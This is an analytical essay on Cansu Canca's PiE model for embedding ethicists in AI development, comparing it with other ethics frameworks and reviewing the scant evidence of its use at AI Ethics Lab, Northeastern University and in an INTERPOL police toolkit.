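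Ethical problem-solving is closer to a traditional review. In the version that Corrêa and colleagues designed for Brazil, developers answer questions drawn from existing law on data protection, children, discrimination and consumer rights. The answers raise or lower the system's impact scores for principles such as privacy. In another survey, which includes some open questions, developers describe the system's intended users and its intended and unintended uses. The board then rates the system's impact as low, intermediate or high on each of six principles, and the company learns why each principle matters, what it should do and how to do it. The board judges from outside, like the boards Canca criticises, but it gives advice and does not block products.

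The 3D model gives developers the most work, since it doesn't require an ethicist or any knowledge of ethical theory. They begin by asking what they are building and whether they should build it. Canca's questions about the health coach, by contrast, start after the company has decided to make one. During development, the team asks how to build the system and why to build it that way. At deployment, they ask where people can use it ethically and whom it will affect. The philosophers behind the model encourage teams to record their answers so that nobody can later deny having considered a risk. They let each company decide whether to put ethicists on its teams, so a company could combine the 3D model's questions with the PiE model.

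### An adviser without a veto

A client can ignore the ethicist it pays, and an ethicist who wants to keep the work may learn to give advice the client likes. Research on technology companies gives some reason to take both risks seriously.

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 empirical studies and found that practitioners have too little training, uneven support from their organisations and few methods that suit their daily work. The PiE model offers training and a method, but the client has to provide the support. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), which draws on 25 interviews and a survey of over 300 people in product management, found that product managers see themselves as "guardrails" rather than "gatekeepers". If neither they nor the ethicist sees it as their job to stop a product, someone more senior has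 to. The study likewise concludes that product teams need commitment from senior leaders to put ethical policies into practice.

Hiring ethicists as employees doesn't remove the problem. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) cites research which found that "ethics owners", employees whose job is ethics, turn responsibility into process management rather than a moral limit on what the company does. The PiE model's playbooks and precedents could have the same effect. Staff who challenge their employer may lose their jobs. The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru left Google in December 2020 and said the company had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. Google fired her colleague Margaret Mitchell in early 2021.

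The strategy service partly answers this objection. If a company has adopted a policy against selling health data to insurers, a manager who approves such a sale over the ethicist's objection also breaks the company's own rule. But outsiders can hold the company to the rule only if they know about it, and Canca complained in 2019 that the public knew little about how technology companies made or used their ethics policies. Supporters of embedded ethics concede that regulation or certification will sometimes be necessary to keep their approach from becoming ethics washing, the use of ethics to improve a company's image without changing what it does.

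A company could also strengthen the ethicist's position, short of granting a veto, by letting the ethicist take disputes directly to the strategy board and requiring managers to explain in writing why they reject advice. These measures would make it harder for managers to ignore advice quietly, though they would not make the ethicist independent.

### What small firms can afford

Canca admits that larger organisations have more resources to apply the model fully, but she thinks start-ups can and should adopt an ethics framework too. She argues that catching problems early saves money. That may be true over the life of a product, but a start-up has to pay the ethicist now and may not survive long enough to see the savings.

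Companies could spend less by having an ethicist based elsewhere join a team's regular meetings, as supporters of embedded ethics suggest, and an incubator could share one ethicist among several start-ups. Corrêa and colleagues aim their service partly at firms that cannot afford their own ethics auditing, and have made their materials freely available. At publication, the service existed only as a simple demonstration. The researchers thought companies might not adopt it unless regulators required it, and warned that without a good board it could turn into "Ethics Washing as a Service". The 3D model is probably cheaper still, but a small team that works through the questions alone has no expert to point out poor answers.

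### People outside the company

In the PiE model, ethicists collaborate mainly with the client's staff. Canca wants the company's ethics team to include people from other departments, but these people are still company insiders. The Lab's user-experience sessions consider how a product affects its users, though the Lab does not say that users attend. The health coach may also affect people who don't use it, such as a flatmate whose conversations the home assistant picks up.

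In *Co-Producing AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) propose giving affected people much more power. Citizens would help decide what problem a system should solve, take part in its design and testing, and oversee it after deployment. Communities would also have a veto, which the PiE model does not give even to the ethicist.

Community participation is also expensive and easy to fake. Participants in the workshops behind the proposal pointed out that people can attend regularly only if the budget covers costs such as childcare and travel. Mushkani and colleagues warn of "participation washing", in which a company invites people but gives them no real influence. Their own workshops had twenty participants, all from research, industry or civil-society organisations, and included no lay citizens. They have not tested the proposal or examined how a community veto would fit with an organisation's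 own accountability.

A company using the PiE model could start smaller, by paying a few outsiders to join the puzzle-solving sessions and publishing its response to what they say. For the health coach, one outsider might work at a firm that plans to offer it to staff, and could tell the team whether employees there would feel free to refuse.

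## Where the model has been used and what is known of its results

AI Ethics Lab has used the PiE model in its consulting since 2018, but it has not said publicly for whom. Canca told Northeastern University (2024) that the Lab helps corporations, start-ups, and organisations such as police forces and hospitals. The Lab says she also advises Fortune 500 companies, which it does not name. Neither the Lab nor any client appears to have published a case study that traces the model's use from the first assessment to a finished product.

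More companies may use the model than have said so publicly, since a company has little reason to advertise a harmful product it nearly released. AI Ethics Lab customises the model's components for each organisation, so outsiders cannot tell what a typical client buys. One client may have worked with an ethicist for months, while another had a single workshop.

### Canca's work at Northeastern University

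More is public about the Responsible AI Practice, the advisory service that Canca directs at Northeastern's Institute for Experiential AI. Canca describes it as similar in spirit to the Lab's work. Northeastern University goes further in its profile of her and says that the PiE model "now forms the basis" of the institute's responsible AI framework. The practice's brochure, Northeastern University's *Responsible AI Practice* (2025), doesn't mention the model, but four of the five services in it closely match the Lab's:

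| AI Ethics Lab | Responsible AI Practice |
|---|---|
| Roadmap | Maturity assessment and action plan |
| Strategy | Governance |
| Analysis | Product and project analysis |
| Training | Training |
| No equivalent | Advice on demand, including an ethics advisory board |

Both organisations divide governance into people, process and playbook, but the practice puts more weight on compliance. It offers to help clients meet regulatory obligations and to audit their models for bias, whereas the Lab advertises that it does not spend its time on "rules, codes, and approvals". The change is probably sensible, since companies have more rules to comply with now than in 2018. But because of it, a client's success with the practice could not be attributed to the PiE model alone.

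The institute names the American telecoms company Verizon as one of its clients. According to Northeastern University's *Resources*, Verizon received a roadmap for responsible AI, a framework for assessing risks and metrics for evaluating its models. The institute's research director, Ricardo Baeza-Yates, said at a Northeastern summit in Oakland that the institute also designed a method for monitoring fairness. Such monitoring usually means checking at intervals whether a system's errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Repeated checks are useful because, as an Airbnb manager said at the summit, populations change, so a fairness rule that works today may not work in a few years. In this the institute goes further than the Lab, whose services include no such check.

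Readers can get Northeastern University's full case study, *Verizon Communications*, by submitting their contact details. In its public summaries, the institute lists what it delivered but doesn't say whether Verizon changed any product as a result. Baeza-Yates said the impact of the fairness method depends on who uses it and whether they get the support they need.

Northeastern University also publishes short accounts of work for clients it does not name. One client was an insurer with an AI system that predicted how long-term disability claims would be resolved. The institute interviewed people with a stake in the system, analysed the data and tested fairness both between groups and between individuals. A system can pass one test and fail the other, for example if it is equally accurate for men and women on average but treats two claimants with nearly identical histories differently. The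 institute then recommended ways to reduce bias and monitor the system.

This case could have tested Canca's claim that ethical work usually improves the product, but the institute doesn't report what the insurer did with the advice.

### An ethics board that cannot block anything

Another unnamed client, a financial firm, hired the institute for six months of advice that included the design of an external ethics advisory board. The institute launched its own board in July 2022, with Canca and Baeza-Yates as co-chairs. TechTarget's *New AI ethics advisory board will deal with challenges* reported that it had 44 members and compared it to an institutional review board (IRB), although Canca had given a talk at Oxford in 2019 called "IRBs for AI: An Unintelligent Choice".

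A company brings a question to Northeastern University's AI Ethics Advisory Board, which chooses the members whose expertise fits, according to the university's article *Northeastern launches AI Ethics Advisory Board to help chart a responsible future*. These members form a subcommittee, look at the question from all relevant perspectives and try to resolve it. "This is not a review board or a compliance board," Canca said. The company is free to ignore the answer, although Baeza-Yates told TechTarget that the board might publicise its recommendations if the technology was risky.

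This arrangement addresses Canca's complaint about power, because companies consult the advisory board voluntarily and receive only advice. Her complaint about distance is harder to address, because the subcommittee may know the subject well but doesn't work beside the developers and considers only what the company asks.

The makers of Canca's health coach, for instance, might ask how to word a consent form but never mention the messages that play on a parent's guilt. The board therefore makes most sense as a supplement to the PiE model for questions that a team has already found but cannot settle.

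Outside commentators were more worried that the board would have too little power. Kashyap Kompella, an industry analyst, welcomed the board because only large organisations tended to have one for ethics. But he told TechTarget that to be effective it must be able to change how companies design and deploy products that breach responsible AI principles. The threat of publicity gives the board some influence over those decisions, but it may also drive companies away. Nigel Duffy, a former AI executive at the accounting firm EY, pointed out that many companies would rather discuss sensitive matters such as bias in-house.

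In Northeastern University's *AI Ethics Advisory Board*, the institute promises independent, "conflict-free" guidance from more than 40 experts. It doesn't say how many cases the board has handled or give an example of advice that a company followed or rejected. Because the board can't force companies to follow its advice, it has less need to justify its decisions publicly than a board with a veto would. But Canca also wanted it to help advance the field, and other companies can learn little from reasoning they never see. The board could publish anonymous summaries without exposing its clients.

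### The police toolkit and the defence chapter

Canca also worked on the Toolkit for Responsible AI Innovation in Law Enforcement, which INTERPOL published in June 2023 with UNICRI, the United Nations' crime and justice research institute. The European Union helped pay for it. According to Northeastern University's *Law enforcement is learning how to use AI more ethically*, the toolkit is based largely on Canca's work. UNICRI credits its own AI centre and INTERPOL's innovation centre, with regular advice from a group of experts set up in November 2020. None of the three organisations calls the toolkit an application of the PiE model.

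The toolkit contains three guidance documents: an introduction, a set of principles and an organisational roadmap. Police forces also get a questionnaire about their readiness for AI, another about the risks of a system, and a workbook. INTERPOL announced a new version in *Revised toolkit empowers law enforcement with responsible AI practices* (2024), with fuller advice on AI strategy, and examples and case studies to show what each question meant and how serious it was.

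Canca first asks a police force whether it needs AI at all, because every new tool adds a risk. She then asks whether the force is ready. In her view, a force that cannot keep data safe, protect privacy or check for bias should start with something modest. These questions come earlier than the ones she asked about the health coach. They are especially useful to the police because most forces that are ready for AI will probably buy it from a vendor, and may have little say in how the system works beyond deciding whether to buy it.

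Canca's example of a hard case is a system that uses crime data to decide where to send patrols. If the police have watched one district more closely than others for decades, they will have recorded more crime there, and the system may send more patrols to the same district. She wants police forces to ask how they could supplement the data and whether a neighbourhood needs more officers or other help, such as social workers.

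This is the kind of question she calls a puzzle. But an ethicist takes part in the PiE model's analysis, whereas the police fill in the questionnaires themselves, so a force that already wants a system could easily give answers that favour it.

Northeastern reports that thousands of officers have trained with the toolkit and that Canca led a session for 60 American police chiefs. The UN and INTERPOL planned further training for executives in five countries. These figures measure attendance. Figures on how many forces cancelled a purchase or changed a contract after using the toolkit would be more informative, but Northeastern gives none.

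The link to the PiE model is weaker still in Canca's work on defence. Her 2023 chapter, *AI Ethics and Governance in Defence Innovation*, discusses how to implement an AI ethics framework and opens with AI's growing role in military operations and the defence industry. The PiE model appears in neither the title nor the opening, so the chapter is not good evidence that anyone has used the model in defence.

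### Endorsements and citations

Several organisations have publicised the PiE model without assessing it. In June 2022 Canca presented it in an online course on AI ethics organised by the GovLab, a research centre at New York University. The Living Library's *AI Ethics*, which announced the lecture, calls the model "comprehensive and structured".

The Boston Global Forum, a policy organisation, recommended the model to policymakers in July 2025 and referred them to the same lecture and to AI Ethics Lab. It considered the model practical and close to its own standards for AI, but reported no case of its use. Salesforce listed the model among ethics frameworks and tools, with only the Lab's own description.

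No independent scholarly evaluation of the model appears to exist. Munn cites Canca without discussing it. In slides hosted by the US National Academies, her colleagues at the Institute for Experiential AI credit her with the point that principles conflict, which is the premise of the PiE model rather than the model itself.

### What studies of similar methods found

The closest evidence therefore comes from other methods. A Canadian research team compared four ethics frameworks at a Montreal start-up with about 25 employees that was developing an AI system to help doctors choose treatments for depression. Acting as outside auditors, the researchers interviewed six people connected with the company and six members of the public, studied the company's documents, and then applied each framework to the same information.

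| Framework | Type | Time taken | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Checklist | 1.5 hours | 9 pages |
| Ethics and Algorithms Toolkit | Step-by-step guide | 4 hours | 12 pages |
| EU Guidelines for Trustworthy AI | Checklist | 9 hours | 15 pages |
| Foresight into AI Ethics Toolkit | Step-by-step guide | 20 hours | 21 pages |

The step-by-step guides were better for discovering problems, because auditors using them had to ask open questions and consult people outside the technical team. The checklists were easier to repeat and so better suited to monitoring. Two of the start-up's managers read the reports and liked the checklists because the results seemed to depend less on who filled them in. One suggested finding problems with a guide and then tracking them with a checklist.

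An analysis under the PiE model starts with the Box and then moves to the optional puzzle-solving sessions. A team working in this order risks looking only for problems that have a slider in the Box, although a good ethicist would look further.

The managers also said that when ethical advice conflicted with legal requirements, the law came first. For instance, they could not explain the algorithm to trial participants as fully as they wanted, because regulators thought a fuller explanation would interfere with a double-blind study, in which neither patients nor doctors may know who is getting which treatment. An ethicist on the team would have faced the same restriction, but might have learned of it before writing the recommendation.

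The study cannot show whether the PiE model works. The researchers wanted frameworks that an outsider could apply, so they left out any that relied on group tutorials or extensive company-wide workshops, which excluded methods like Canca's. They also studied only one company, which had already spent hours discussing its ethical standards, and did not measure whether the reports led it to change the product.

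Research on embedded ethicists is closer to Canca's approach, but it has produced no comparable figures. *Embedded Ethics in Practice* (2024) describes embedding as "particularly productive" for making health AI projects sensitive to new concerns and for keeping ethics from becoming an afterthought. Its source for this claim is work by Tigard, who is now on Canca's team at Northeastern. In *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* (2026), developers in focus groups suggested adding bioethicists to research teams. This is good evidence that some developers want the help, but it doesn't show whether the help works.

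*Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care* (2025) comes from a project with its own embedded ethicists. It favours embedding but warns that an ethicist so close to the daily work may neglect more fundamental questions, such as the growing influence of big technology companies on health care. The same could happen under the PiE model if an ethicist greatly improved the consent screen of a hospital's new tool without asking whether the hospital should depend on the tool's supplier.

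Even the role of the embedded ethicist is still unsettled. In 2025, Canca hosted a Northeastern University workshop, *Who Are Embedded Ethicists?*, whose questions included what training these ethicists should have and what they do once they join a team. Researchers will find it hard to compare results while the role varies so much between projects.

Such tests are rare across the field. Of the 161 studies of industry practice that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 relied mainly on interviews and only two included controlled experiments. Interviews can show why developers ignore a tool, but they are a poor way to find out whether it made a product less harmful.

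Comparing a company before and after it hired the Lab would not isolate the Lab's effect either, because the company might have improved without help. Deng and colleagues found that fairness testing, documentation and specialised ethics jobs had become more common in studies published since 2023. Canca has noticed some of this progress too, telling Context that developers now know to be careful with facial recognition, though it is still very hard to make organisations pay enough attention to bias in less well-known systems.

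A fairer test would compare similar teams with and without an ethicist over the same period. Clients that adopted the Lab's procedures for recording decisions may already have some of the data. They could compare a team's original plan with the ethicist's advice and what the company released.
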